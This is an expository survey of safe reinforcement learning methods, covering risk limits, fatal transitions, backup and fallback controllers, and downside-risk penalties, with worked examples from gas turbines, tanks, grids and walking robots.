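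### Maximising value under a limit on risk

Designers rarely want the lowest possible risk, since an idle plant is usually safer than a working one. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore look for the highest expected return among the policies that keep the risk within a limit $\omega$:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho^\pi(s)\le\omega$$

The limit applies to every starting state of interest, and $V^\pi$ is averaged over those states. (The letters $\rho$ and $\omega$ had other meanings in the previous section.) If $\omega$ is too low, no policy satisfies the limit. This approach now usually goes under the heading *constrained criteria*, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) cites Geibel and Wysotzki as its example.

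The best policy under such a limit may have to choose actions at random. Suppose a run consists of one choice between a safe action, worth 1 with no risk, and a bold action, worth 2 with a risk of 0.2. If the limit $\omega$ is 0.1, an agent that always makes the same choice has to take the safe action and gets 1. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose gets 1.5 on average, with a risk of 0.1. Geibel and Wysotzki still consider only policies that always take the same action in a given state, partly because their behaviour is easier to predict.

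Their algorithm combines the two quantities into one score:

$$\xi\,V^\pi(s)-\rho^\pi(s)$$

The agent keeps separate estimates of expected return and risk, updates both after each transition, and picks the action with the best score. If two actions tie, it takes the one with the higher expected return. The weight $\xi$ starts at 0, so the agent first learns a policy with roughly the lowest possible risk. If that policy's risk exceeds $\omega$, the limit is too strict. Otherwise the algorithm raises $\xi$ a little, resumes learning from the existing estimates, and repeats both steps until the risk of some state of interest rises above $\omega$.

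Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a similar rule for the 2001 version, which stops when the number of states with a risk below $\omega$ starts to fall. She contrasts this order, cautious first and bolder later, with Mihatsch and Neuneier's 2002 paper on risk-sensitive learning. They advised that the agent take risks early, while it still has much to learn, and become careful afterwards.

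If return and risk have the same discount factor, maximising the score is the same as maximising the ordinary return with a penalty of $1/\xi$ for entering an error state, where $\xi$ is the weight. The designer therefore chooses the acceptable probability of an error, and the algorithm searches for the matching penalty.

This search can miss good policies. If the example had a third action, worth 1.4 with a risk of 0.1, that action would be within the limit and better than the safe action, but no weight would select it. The safe action has the best score when $\xi$ is below 0.2, and the bold action has the best score when $\xi$ is above 0.2. The algorithm would therefore choose the safe action, worth 1. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that their solutions are generally suboptimal. They can guarantee that learning converges for a fixed $\xi$ only if the two discount factors are equal.

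### A grid with dangerous edges

Geibel and Wysotzki first tried the algorithm on a six-by-six grid. The eleven cells in the left column and the bottom row are error states. One goal is beside them, at (2,2), and the other is in the opposite corner, at (6,6). The agent can choose any of four directions, but 21 percent of the time it moves in one of the other three instead. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. An error carries no penalty, but it ends the run, so the agent can no longer reach a goal. The return has a discount factor of 0.9, and the risk limit is 0.13.

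The policy with the lowest risk kept all 25 remaining cells within the limit and had a mean value of 0.442. From (3,3), for example, it led to the distant goal instead of the near one. The policy with the highest value reached 0.46, only 4 percent higher, but two cells, (5,2) and (2,5), exceeded the limit. The algorithm stopped at $\xi=0.64$ with a policy between these two that also kept all 25 cells within the limit.

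Heger's worst-case objective rates these policies equally, because under any of them a series of slips can move the agent into an error state before it reaches a goal, which gives a return of 0.

### A tank that must not overflow

The larger experiment concerned a tank that feeds a distillation column. The column works best if the outflow from the tank stays at 0.8, so the reward at each of the 16 steps is minus the squared deviation from 0.8. But the inflow is random, and the agent enters an error state if the level in the tank falls below 0.25 or rises above 0.75.

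In this task, the policy with the best return is dangerous. A controller that always sets the outflow to 0.8 has a return of 0 in every run, the highest possible. But the inflow is heavy at first, so the average level rises from 0.4 to 0.74 in four steps. Given the spread and correlation of the inflows in the experiment, the level is above 0.75 at that point in about 30 percent of runs.

Criteria based on the return cannot detect the risk of overflow, because the constant outflow has the best mean, the best worst case and no variance. Geibel and Wysotzki confirmed this with Mihatsch and Neuneier's algorithm, which has a parameter that moves it from risk-seeking towards worst-case behaviour. Changing the parameter did not change what the algorithm learned. This is the strongest argument for a separate risk signal, although a designer could also have penalised overflow in the reward.

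Li and colleagues, who posed the tank problem in 2002, had solved it by mathematical optimisation, which gave a fixed schedule of outflows. Geibel and Wysotzki trained one controller that also followed a fixed schedule and another that could observe the level. The table gives the total squared deviation from 0.8, so lower is better. The results for the two learned controllers are averages over ten training runs, each followed by 1,000 test runs.

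| Controller | Risk limit 0.2 | Risk limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, observes the level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The controller that observes the level did best at both limits, but it used information that Li and colleagues' schedule does not. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one did better at a limit of 0.2 and worse at 0.1. The advantage of learning is that, unlike the optimisation, it does not require normally distributed inflows and a linear system.

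To show this, Geibel and Wysotzki added limits on the concentrations of two substances in the tank and gave the inflow concentrations a distribution with two peaks. The lowest risk the algorithm found was 0.062, so it would have found no solution for a risk limit of 0.05. They expected that more information about the inflows would lower the risk. A controller that receives only the time cannot detect that the tank is nearly full, but a record of having kept the outflow shut would make this possible. The formula therefore gives the risk conditional on the state description, and omitting a relevant measurement can make a dangerous situation appear to have only average risk.

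### Learning from errors the agent should not make

The main objection to this method is that the agent has to enter error states to learn how to avoid them. García and Fernández (2014) point out in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that it has to do so repeatedly. If the risk estimates start at zero, then until the first error all actions tie at $\xi=0$ and the tie-break makes the agent pursue reward alone.

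Estimating the probability of a rare error takes many runs. For a risk of 1 percent, a standard error of half a percentage point requires about 400 runs, of which about four will end in error. Those errors do almost no harm in a simulator, but in a real chemical plant they could be four explosions. The limit $\omega$ applies to the finished policy, so it does not restrict the risk while the agent is learning. Law observes that learning algorithms assume the agent can start again after each fatal mistake, which is rarely possible in real life.

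García and Fernández used a business simulator in which an agent managed a company against five hand-coded competitors. Each run lasted 52 decisions unless the company went bankrupt by losing more than 10 percent of its net assets. The learner that estimated the probability of bankruptcy encountered too few bankruptcies to learn it.

Their own method treats unfamiliar states as risky, so the agent doesn't have to reach error states to learn which states to avoid. The agent starts by imitating a safe but mediocre controller and stores the states it meets. It then adds small random changes to its actions to find improvements. A state has a risk of 0 if it lies within a set distance of a stored state and 1 otherwise. In risky states, the original controller takes over. In the business simulator, this agent earned more than the agent with the learned risk function and went bankrupt less often.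 With smaller random changes, it never went bankrupt but earned less.

García and Fernández's method needs a safe controller to begin with. It treats unfamiliar states as risky, so it flags harmless states far from the stored ones and misses a cliff edge close to a stored state. They acknowledge that some failures are unavoidable if the familiar region borders directly on error states. Another option is to train a predictor on past accidents, if there are enough records of them.

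### Estimating risk before the first error

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that the agent can recognise unsafe states up to a fixed number of steps away, as a robot with a camera can see a staircase without falling down it. The agent does not know how reliably its own actions work, but a safe step teaches it as much about this as an accident does. It can therefore learn about risk without entering an unsafe state.

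For each state and action, the agent keeps a count for every possible next state. Each observed transition adds 1 to the count of the state it reached, and the estimated probability $\bar p$ of a next state is its count divided by the total. The initial counts, called the prior, represent the designer's beliefs before any data is observed. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities.

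The agent then estimates the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next $m$ steps. An unsafe state has a risk of 1, and a safe state has a risk of 0 when no steps remain. The agent works backwards from there:

$$\bar\rho^{\,n+1}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar\rho^{\,n}(s'),\qquad \bar\rho^{\,n}(s)=\min_a\bar\rho^{\,n}(s,a)$$

Because it uses the minimum, the estimate is for an agent that takes the safest actions it knows after the first one. It can be too low for an agent that later takes riskier actions.

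An estimate based on two observations deserves less trust than one based on two hundred. Mitta and colleagues therefore also approximate the variance $\bar V$ of the agent's belief about the risk, and compute an upper bound:

$$\bar\rho^{\,m}(s,a)+\sqrt{\bar V\,\frac{C}{1-C}}$$

Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and variance, implies that the agent can be at least $100\,C$ percent confident that the true risk is no higher than this. The guarantee is only approximate here because the mean and variance are approximations.

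Suppose the agent is next to an unsafe cell and wants to step away from it. Its action has five possible outcomes, with a count of 12 for the intended one and 1 for each of the others. The estimated risk of slipping into the unsafe cell is 1/16, or 6.25 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percent. At $C=0.8$, the formula adds two standard deviations, so the bound is 18 percent. After 84 more moves that all go as intended, the estimate falls to 1 percent and the bound to 3 percent.

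The agent considers only actions whose bound is within a limit $\Phi_{max}$, and chooses the one with the highest expected return. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, so it can exceed the limit. The required confidence $C$ also falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state. This lets it try more actions, but even actions it has never tried there lose their safety margin.

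### Crossing a slippery bridge

Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with a narrow bridge between unsafe areas. The agent moved as intended 96 percent of the time, could see two steps ahead and estimated its risk over two steps. A run ended when the agent reached the goal or an unsafe cell, or after 400 steps. The table gives results for the version with five actions, averaged over ten agents. The results are percentages because some agents had more runs than others.

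| Initial counts, intended : each other outcome | Risk limit | Runs | Reached the goal | Entered an unsafe cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.33 | 500 | 81% | 10.8% |
| 1 : 1 | 0.01 | 1,500 | 34% | 27.9% |
| 12 : 1 | 0.33 | 500 | 85% | 6.4% |
| 12 : 1 | 0.01 | 500 | 77% | 0.1% |
| 96 : 1 | 0.01 | 500 | 81% | 2.9% |
| 96 : 1 | 0.0033 | 500 | 84% | 0.2% |
| Q-learning with a penalty | none | 1,500 | 28% | 66.0% |

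All the agents that estimated their risk entered unsafe cells far less often than the Q-learner. Most also learned to cross the bridge sooner, because fewer of their early runs ended in an unsafe cell.

A stricter limit did not always make the agent safer. With equal initial counts, the agent had no information about which actions worked, and at a limit of 0.01 it rejected all of them as soon as it saw an unsafe cell. It then picked one at random, and if nothing bad happened, it rated that action the safest and kept repeating it. One agent chose to stay put and remained in its cell until it slipped.

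More accurate initial counts did not always help either. Counts of 96 to 1 match the true probabilities, but at a limit of 0.01 they led to many more failures than counts of 12 to 1. The agent with accurate counts correctly estimated a 1 percent chance of slipping into a neighbouring unsafe cell, so the limit allowed it to walk beside one. The other agent overestimated this chance at 6.25 percent and kept a cell further away. The limit covers only the next two steps, but a crossing takes at least 22, so small risks that are each within the limit can add up to more than 1 percent over a run. A designer who wants to limit the risk of a whole run has to set a stricter limit for each step, as the result for 0.0033 shows.

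Caution can also prevent the agent from completing its task. When the agent could also move diagonally, counts of 12 to 1 with a limit of 0.01 produced fewer than 18 crossings in 500 runs. Raising the limit to 0.33 increased crossings to about 445 and failures from 14.5 to 38.9. Mitta and colleagues accept that an agent with any guarantee of safety may have to leave parts of its environment unexplored.

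They also tested the method on a small game of Pacman, in which the agent had to collect two pieces of food without being caught by a ghost. Training stopped once the agent had won more than 75 percent of its games. This took 311 games when the agent looked two steps ahead and 275 when it looked three, while a Q-learner lost all 1,500 of its games. The extra step may have helped the agent avoid corridors from which it could no longer escape. But looking further ahead also raises the estimated risk of every action, so a lower limit might have had the same effect. The difference could also be due to chance, since only one agent was trained for each setting.

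## Fatal transitions: a threshold on the reward of one step, 2008

An agent that looks two or three steps ahead can still enter a situation it cannot escape. Hans and colleagues at Siemens dealt with this problem in gas turbine control, where a decision may cause damage several steps later. In their definitions, they start from a single bad reward and work backwards to the states and actions that make it unavoidable.

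### From a fatal step to a safe policy

The labels for actions and states build on the fatal transition, one whose reward lies below $\tau$:

| Label | Action | State |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | can produce a fatal transition | (no such label) |
| Supercritical | can lead to a supercritical state | no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow |
| Critical | neither fatal nor supercritical, but can lead to a critical state | not supercritical, but has at least one fatal or supercritical action |
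| Safe | none of the above | neither critical nor supercritical |

"Can" means with any positive probability. The car that slides on ice towards a wall is in a supercritical state. In a critical state, a fatal transition is still avoidable, but one wrong action can make it unavoidable. In a safe state, no single action can do that, although some actions may lead to a critical state.

A policy is safe if it takes only safe actions in safe states and, from every critical state, reaches a safe state after a finite number of transitions, none of them fatal.

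These conditions exclude even some policies that never cause a fatal transition. For the can-collecting robot with $\tau=-1$, a low charge is a critical state, because searching is fatal there but recharging is not. A high charge is a safe state, but searching on a high charge is a critical action, because half the time it leaves the charge low. The only safe policy is to wait on a high charge and recharge on a low one. This policy has a value of 10 from a high charge. Searching on a high charge and recharging on a low one has a value of 13.8 and never needs a rescue either, but the definition excludes it. The extra margin makes sense for an agent that is still exploring and may be wrong about what recharging does, but a finished controller in a well-understood environment does not need it.

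For a single transition, the fatal label is a shortfall test, since any reward below $\tau$ is fatal, however far below it is. For an action, it is a worst-case test, since an action is fatal if its worst possible reward is below $\tau$. Actions A, B and C from the earlier comparison are all fatal at $\tau=0$, although they fall short 10, 30 and 1 percent of the time. If rewards contained normally distributed noise, every action would be fatal at every threshold, because a normal distribution has no lower limit.

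If we count every fatal transition as entering an error state, a state is supercritical when every policy has some chance of reaching an error state from it. Hans and colleagues in effect set the limit on that chance to zero.

### A turbine that hums

To test their approach, Hans and colleagues wrote BurnSim, a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. The operator wants as much power as possible, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. The state consists of the fuel $f$, between 0 and 1, and the humming $h$. At each step the agent can decrease the fuel by 0.05, keep it, or increase it by 0.05. The new fuel $f'$ determines the new humming and the reward:

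$$h'=\max\left(2f'h,\ \frac{f'}{5}\right),\qquad r=4f'^2-\left(\frac{h'-f'/5}{5}\right)^2$$

The threshold is $\tau=-1$. Above a fuel level of 0.5 the humming grows at every step, and below 0.5 it falls to a minimum of $f'/5$. Keeping the fuel at 0.5 with minimal humming gives a reward of exactly 1 per step. To earn more on average, the agent has to raise the fuel above 0.5 for a while and lower it again before the humming grows too large.

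Suppose the turbine's fuel is 0.90 and its humming is 5.0. The step that brought it there earned 2.31, about twice what the best policy earns on average. The table shows what can happen next.

| Action | Next fuel | Next humming | Reward | Best reward on the step after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decrease | 0.85 | 8.5 | 0.11 | −4.67 |
| keep | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.13 | −6.27 |
| increase | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.14 | −8.21 |

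If the agent decreases the fuel, the humming becomes 2 × 0.85 × 5 = 8.5 and the reward is 2.89 − 2.78 = 0.11. If it decreases the fuel again, the humming becomes 2 × 0.80 × 8.5 = 13.6 and the reward is 2.56 − 7.23 = −4.67. Any other two actions give an even lower second reward. The state is therefore supercritical, although neither the last reward nor any possible next reward is negative. Ranking the actions by their next reward also puts them in the wrong order, with the action that leads to the worst outcome first.

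A fatal transition can become unavoidable much earlier than this. Always decreasing the fuel gives the turbine its best chance, because less fuel means less humming at every later step. Even so, starting from fuel 0.90, this can save the turbine only if the humming is at most about 0.73. If the humming starts at 0.74, the first five decreases earn positive rewards, but the eighth earns −1.05, which is fatal.

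BurnSim also shows a weakness of using the reward as a safety signal. A humming of 8 is fatal at fuel 0.50, where the reward is −1.50, but not at fuel 0.90, where the extra power raises the reward to 0.79. If the damage depends only on the humming, the designer should limit the humming directly and treat anything above that limit as an error state.

### The lowest reward to come

Before the agent tries an action, it needs an estimate of how badly things could go afterwards. The safety function provides this estimate, and Hans and colleagues suggest using the min-reward function $R^\pi_{min}(s,a)$ for it. This is the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took action $a$ and then followed a backup policy $\pi$. If that reward is below $\tau$, the agent should not take the action.

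The backup policy is there to bring the plant back to an area the agent already knows to be safe. It takes over when the agent reaches an unknown state and cannot choose a safe action. Many existing plants already have a basic controller that can do this. For BurnSim, a simple one increases the fuel at 0.40 or below and decreases it otherwise. With this backup, the min-rewards at fuel 0.90 and humming 0.70 are:

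| First action | Next reward | Lowest reward, with the backup in control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| decrease | 2.85 | −0.83 |
| keep | 3.19 | −5.00 |
| increase | 3.56 | −20.84 |

All three actions have a high next reward, but only the first keeps every later reward above −1. This state is critical.

BurnSim's formulas give these figures exactly, but an agent has to learn them. During exploration it records its actions and the lowest reward that followed each one under the backup policy. It then fits a quadratic function of fuel and humming to these records and uses the function to predict the min-reward of actions it has not tried. These predictions are specific to the backup policy. A poor backup policy lowers the min-reward of actions that a better one could have followed safely, so the agent rejects them unnecessarily.

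When a plant has no safe controller, the agent needs to learn a backup policy from data. Ordinary reinforcement learning is unsuitable because the policy with the best return may accept an occasional fatal step. Hans and colleagues therefore change the Bellman equation so that it maximises the lowest reward to come:

$$Q^*_{min}(s,a)=\min_{s'}\ \min\Big(r(s,a,s'),\ \max_{a'}Q^*_{min}(s',a')\Big)$$

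For each possible next state, the agent takes the smaller of the immediate reward and the lowest reward it would receive afterward if it acted as well as possible. It then takes the lowest of these values across the next states.

Heger's equation also assumes the worst next state, but it adds up the rewards, so good steps can make up for a bad one. A run with rewards of 3, 3 and −2 has an undiscounted total of 4, so it ranks above a run with three rewards of 0. It ranks below that run if the two are compared by their lowest reward, which is the right order if a reward of −2 means a damaged turbine.

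Because the equation contains no sum and no discount factor, it has more than one solution. For example, in a plant whose rewards never fall below −1,000, setting every value to −1,000 satisfies it. Hans and colleagues therefore ask for a non-trivial solution. One can find it by starting with values that are too high and letting them fall, as in Heger's $\hat Q$-learning.

The threshold $\tau$ does not appear in the equation, so the same backup policy works for any threshold. The equation also omits the requirement to return to a safe state, so a policy that stays in critical states forever, always avoiding the fatal action, can satisfy the equation.

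### Exploring without a fatal step

An agent with a safety function and a backup policy can explore if a safe policy exists and the agent starts in a safe state. Hans and colleagues add a rule that makes the agent expand the known area gradually. The starting state has level 0. A new state found by trying an action gets a level one higher than the state before it, while a new state found under the backup policy gets the current level. The agent tries all the actions it considers safe at one level before moving to the next.

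In the first of two experiments, the agent used the simple fuel controller as its backup. It rounded the humming to the nearest 0.02 and used a graph of the transitions it had seen to plan routes back to partly explored states. In the second, it learned its backup policy from 324 recorded transitions produced by a teacher. It grouped similar states and planned its routes with ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target.

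Both agents explored large parts of the state space without a fatal transition. The second explored less, which Hans and colleagues attribute to the short recording. The learned backup was not as safe as it could have been, so the agent ruled out actions too early.

They then used the collected data to train controllers in two ways. The first was dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation repeatedly over the known states; here they treated an unknown state like its nearest known neighbour. The second was Neural Fitted Q-Iteration, which trained a neural network on the recorded transitions. The table gives each controller's average reward; the highest possible is 1.166.

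| Source of the data | Dynamic programming | Neural Fitted Q-Iteration |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, simple controller as backup | 1.164 | 1.166 |
| Second experiment, learned backup | 1.132 | 1.166 |

Although safe exploration covered a smaller area, the lowest score was only 3 percent below the optimum, and the neural network found the optimal policy in both experiments. Safe exploration can therefore produce good enough data to learn from, at least in this task.

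The task is easy, however, with only two state variables and three actions. Hans and colleagues left high-dimensional problems and tests on a real plant to future work. BurnSim is also deterministic, so an action in a given state is either certain to be fatal or certain not to be. The experiments therefore don't test how well the method detects a fatal outcome that occurs one time in a hundred.

The safety function also does not estimate its own error, as the paper acknowledges. If it predicts a min-reward of −0.9 and the prediction is 0.2 too high, the agent will treat a fatal action as safe and try it.

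### Risk in an environment without chance

Hans and colleagues distinguish their approach from the three earlier ones of Heger, of Neuneier and Mihatsch, and of Geibel. They write that in a deterministic environment "those approaches collapse to standard RL methods". Their own approach still differs from standard RL in that case, because a turbine can break down even when nothing is random.

The claim is correct for Heger's worst-case objective. If every action has one outcome, a policy that always makes the same choices produces only one run from a given starting state. The worst return, CVaR and value at risk then all equal the average return, and the variance is zero.

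Neuneier and Mihatsch's algorithm also reduces to ordinary learning. Geibel and Wysotzki describe it as a transformation of temporal difference errors, the gaps between what the agent predicted and what it then observed. In a deterministic environment, these errors are zero once the agent has learned the correct values, so the transformation has no effect.

But the claim fails for error states. Suppose a chemical plant operator can choose an action that earns 10 and certainly causes an explosion, or one that earns 5 and ends the run harmlessly. An ordinary learner picks the first. Geibel's method picks the second, because the first has a risk of 1, which exceeds any limit below 1. In a deterministic environment, the risk of a fixed policy is always 0 or 1, so the limit becomes a ban on error states.

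The claim could be defended if it meant only that a standard algorithm would suffice once the designer changed the rewards, since Geibel and Wysotzki's weighted score can amount to a penalty on error states. But the claim would then also apply to the approach of Hans and colleagues, because a designer could just as well put a large penalty on fatal transitions. In BurnSim the two definitions of danger are almost interchangeable, because the reward depends only on the state the turbine reaches, so all states with a reward below −1 could serve as error states.

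Their stronger objection is that the earlier methods either assume known dynamics or tolerate undesirable states during exploration. Geibel's agent learns where the error states are by entering them, whereas the turbine agent is supposed to learn without taking any fatal step.

### A charge for each shortfall

A rule that forbids any possibility of a fatal step can make useful work impossible. Gosavi and Parulekar, in *Solving Markov Decision Processes with Downside Risk Adjustment*, keep the threshold on the reward of one step but charge the agent for shortfalls instead of forbidding them. In a task that goes on indefinitely, the agent maximises

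$$\bar r-\theta\,P(r<\tau)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward per step, $P(r<\tau)$ is the long-run share of steps that fall short, and $\theta$ is a weight. They call this share the downside risk. The formula is equivalent to subtracting $\theta$ from every reward below $\tau$ and then maximising the ordinary average, so standard algorithms need only a small change.

One of their examples is a production line that becomes more likely to break down the longer it runs without maintenance. Each day the operator can either produce or maintain the line. A line that has run for $d$ days since its last maintenance survives the next day of production with probability $0.99^d$. A repair costs 10 and maintenance costs 3. With $\tau=-5$ only a repair counts as a shortfall, and with $\theta=10$ the agent treats a repair as if it cost 20.

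Gosavi and Parulekar report that the best policy without the charge is to maintain the line once it has run for 8 days, and that the charge brings this forward to 6 days. The published probabilities and costs yield the following figures, to which we can add two other policies for comparison:

| Maintain after | Cost per day | Share of days with a repair | Cost per day including the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
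| 8 days | 0.573 | 3.0% | 0.871 |
| 6 days | 0.597 | 2.1% | 0.807 |
| 5 days | 0.632 | 1.6% | 0.797 |
| 1 day | 1.5 | 0% | 1.5 |

Maintaining the line after 6 days instead of 8 raises the cost by 4 percent and reduces repairs by almost a third. (By these figures, 5 days would be slightly better still at $\theta=10$. The 6-day policy is best for weights between about 4 and 7.7.)

The last row shows what the operator gives up by ruling out repairs altogether. The line cannot fail on the first day after a service, but it can on any later day, so the operator would have to alternate between production and maintenance. Under a safe policy in the sense of Hans and colleagues, the line would not produce at all, because the first day of production already leads to a critical state. Gosavi and Parulekar similarly object that minimising downside risk alone would stop all production.

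Their second example adds a stock of finished products and random customer demand. The charge lowered the downside risk, essentially the probability of a failure, by 61 percent, from 0.0106 to 0.0041. It also lowered the average reward by 23 percent, from 0.0342 to 0.0263. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much a failure costs beyond the repair bill.

The penalty is the same for a small shortfall as for a large one. In a third example, with only two steps, Gosavi and Parulekar also tried a penalty proportional to the squared shortfall and obtained the same policy. They prefer to penalize the probability of a shortfall because the squared shortfall can become very large and disrupt the learning algorithm. Either way, the designer has to tune the penalty's weight. In their experiments, useful weights were between 7 and 12 for the probability and between 1 and 3 for the squared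 shortfall.

### Fallback policies since 2018

Later work still pairs an exploring agent with a more cautious policy that takes over when necessary, but it differs in what triggers the switch and how much the designer must know beforehand.

*Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) presents SHERPA, an algorithm that does not use a safety function for the whole environment. SHERPA assumes that the agent can sense nearby fatal states and knows its own dynamics within certain bounds. It searches for temporary backups as the agent explores. In simulation, it kept a simplified quadrotor out of dangerous states. Aircraft altitude control required an extended version.

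#### Learning the fallback in simulation

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, train a safety policy in simulation, where falls do no harm, and then use it to protect a second policy that learns to reach different goals. Part of their risk estimate closely resembles the min-reward function. Let $m(s)$ be the margin that remains before a failure, so that a negative value means the agent has failed. After each transition, the estimate moves towards

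$$(1-\gamma)\,m(s')+\gamma\min\big(m(s'),\ Q(s',a')\big)$$

where $a'$ is the safety policy's next action. With $\gamma=1$ this would be the lowest margin to come. A discount factor below 1 makes the result slightly less exact, but it removes the arbitrary solutions that the 2008 equation allows. The method also estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to bring the agent back to a stable region. For both quantities it uses the average of the worst 10 percent of predicted outcomes, a CVaR, in place of the absolute worst case.

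The protected agent made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 training steps on a cart that balances a pole, and at most 7 in a million steps on a simulated drone. Some runs on each task had none. A learner without protection made far more mistakes, but it reached about 98 percent of the goals on the cart task. The protected agent reached 70 percent because the safety policy kept the cart away from goals near the edge.

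The results depended heavily on the safety policy. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four for the cart. With one of them, all three runs were free of mistakes, while the worst led to more than 25. All the mistakes on this task happened after the safety policy had taken control, so the agent had switched too late. In a typical failure, the networks that estimate the risk gave very different values beforehand, a sign that their training data included little of that situation. Switching earlier eliminated the mistakes, but then the agent reached very few of its goals.

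#### When the fallback itself fails

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, use a simpler trigger. A recovery policy takes over whenever a walking robot leaves a region around its upright position, and returns control once the robot is back inside. The learning algorithm normally assumes that the agent chose every action in its data, so SafeExplorer updates the agent's policy only from steps inside the region, while still counting rewards received during recovery towards the return. It also trains the agent to imitate the recovery policy, using only successful recoveries.

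The table compares the average number of falls during training with the average for PPO, a standard learning algorithm without a recovery policy. HalfCheetah and Ant are simulated walking robots, and Go1 is a simulation of a commercial four-legged robot.

| Robot | Falls, PPO | Falls, SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction if the recovery policy's own training counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21.3-fold |
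| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The last column matters most to someone who has no recovery policy yet, because learning one also involves falls. The comparison becomes more favourable if several agents can share a recovery policy.

On Ant, 8.7 percent of recoveries ended in a fall. With two earlier recovery methods, which Daneshmand and colleagues adapted to the same setup, the robot fell more than 50,000 times, which was worse than using no recovery policy. On another robot, Walker2D, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before training begins, and discarding it if the rate is too low. In the 2008 terminology, a backup that often fails cannot turn a critical state into a safe one, and an agent that relies on it will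 keep returning to critical states.

#### A guarantee on average cost

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a guarantee in a realistic setting. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data. The designer gives each undesirable event a cost and sets a budget $d$ for the expected discounted total over a run. Before each step, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking its chosen action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches $d$, the cautious policy takes over.

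For example, let the budget be 5, the cost so far 3.2, the pessimistic estimate 2.5 and the discount at this point 0.8. The sum is 3.2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5.2, which exceeds the budget, so the agent has to fall back. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty about the environment. If further data lowers the estimate to 2.0, the sum is 4.8 and the agent may try the action. Like the min-reward function, SOOPER evaluates what happens if the agent takes one step of its own and then hands over control, but it adds up costs, while the 2008 method uses the single worst reward.

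The agent trains in a learned model of the environment. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid needing the cautious policy when it can do better on its own.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every learning episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the dynamics are smooth with known constants, and that the agent's uncertainty estimates are reliable. They tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within its budget throughout.

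This guarantee is weaker than the one Hans and colleagues wanted, because an expected cost within the budget still allows an occasional very bad run. But it applies to a much wider range of problems. The proof assumes normally distributed noise, under which hardly any action could have zero probability of a fatal transition. Wendl and colleagues leave open two extensions that a working turbine would need: limits that hold with high probability in particular states, and learning from one continuous run without resets.

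Fallback policies are not always meant to prevent damage. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) switch between a learned policy and a reliable but slower controller so that the system eventually reaches its goal and stays there. They state that their method does not detect or prevent violations of safety limits. A controller that is certain to reach its goal may still make a fatal transition on the way, so a designer has to check the steps in between before using it as a backup in the 2008 sense.

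## Labelling the steps before an accident, from 2012

A fallback controller helps only if it takes over while the accident is still avoidable. For example, the BurnSim turbine at fuel 0.90 with a humming of 0.74 can no longer be saved, although the fatal step is still eight steps away. In a record of this run, only the last step is obviously bad. To train a risk predictor on such records, one has to decide how many of the earlier steps to label as risky too.

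Hans and colleagues' definition of supercritical states solves this in principle, because it covers everything that can follow from a state. But applying it requires knowing the plant well or estimating the lowest future reward. Since 2012, researchers have tried easier ways to get an early label.

### Distance from familiar states

The rule by which García and Fernández treat unfamiliar states as risky dates from 2012 and needs no record of accidents. For a new state $s$, their agent measures the Euclidean (straight-line) distance $d$ to every stored state $s_i$ and assigns the risk

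$$\varrho(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \min_i d(s,s_i)<\theta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The distance threshold $\theta$ is the radius of the familiar region around each stored state. When the agent is inside one of these regions, it repeats the action stored with the nearest state, with a small random change added. Otherwise, the original safe controller chooses the action.

This label can come many steps before an accident, since it marks the point where the agent leaves familiar states. Whether it comes early enough depends on $\theta$. Suppose the turbine has once passed safely through a state with fuel 0.90 and humming 0.70. A state with the same fuel and humming 0.74 is only 0.04 away, so at $\theta=0.05$ the agent treats it as familiar even though it is already lost. At $\theta=0.02$, a controller that keeps decreasing the fuel would take over once the humming reached 0.72,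 just in time. But the smaller radius also marks many harmless states as risky, so the agent has less room to explore.

García and Fernández rule out such cases by assuming that all error states lie in the unfamiliar region and that the stored actions never lead from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one. The distance formula doesn't ensure this, so the designer has to choose $\theta$ to make it true. The distance also depends on the units. If the humming is measured in hundredths, the distance of 0.04 becomes 4, and the two states are no longer close. García and Fernández acknowledge that Euclidean distance suits many problems poorly, and they chose tasks in which other researchers had already used it successfully.

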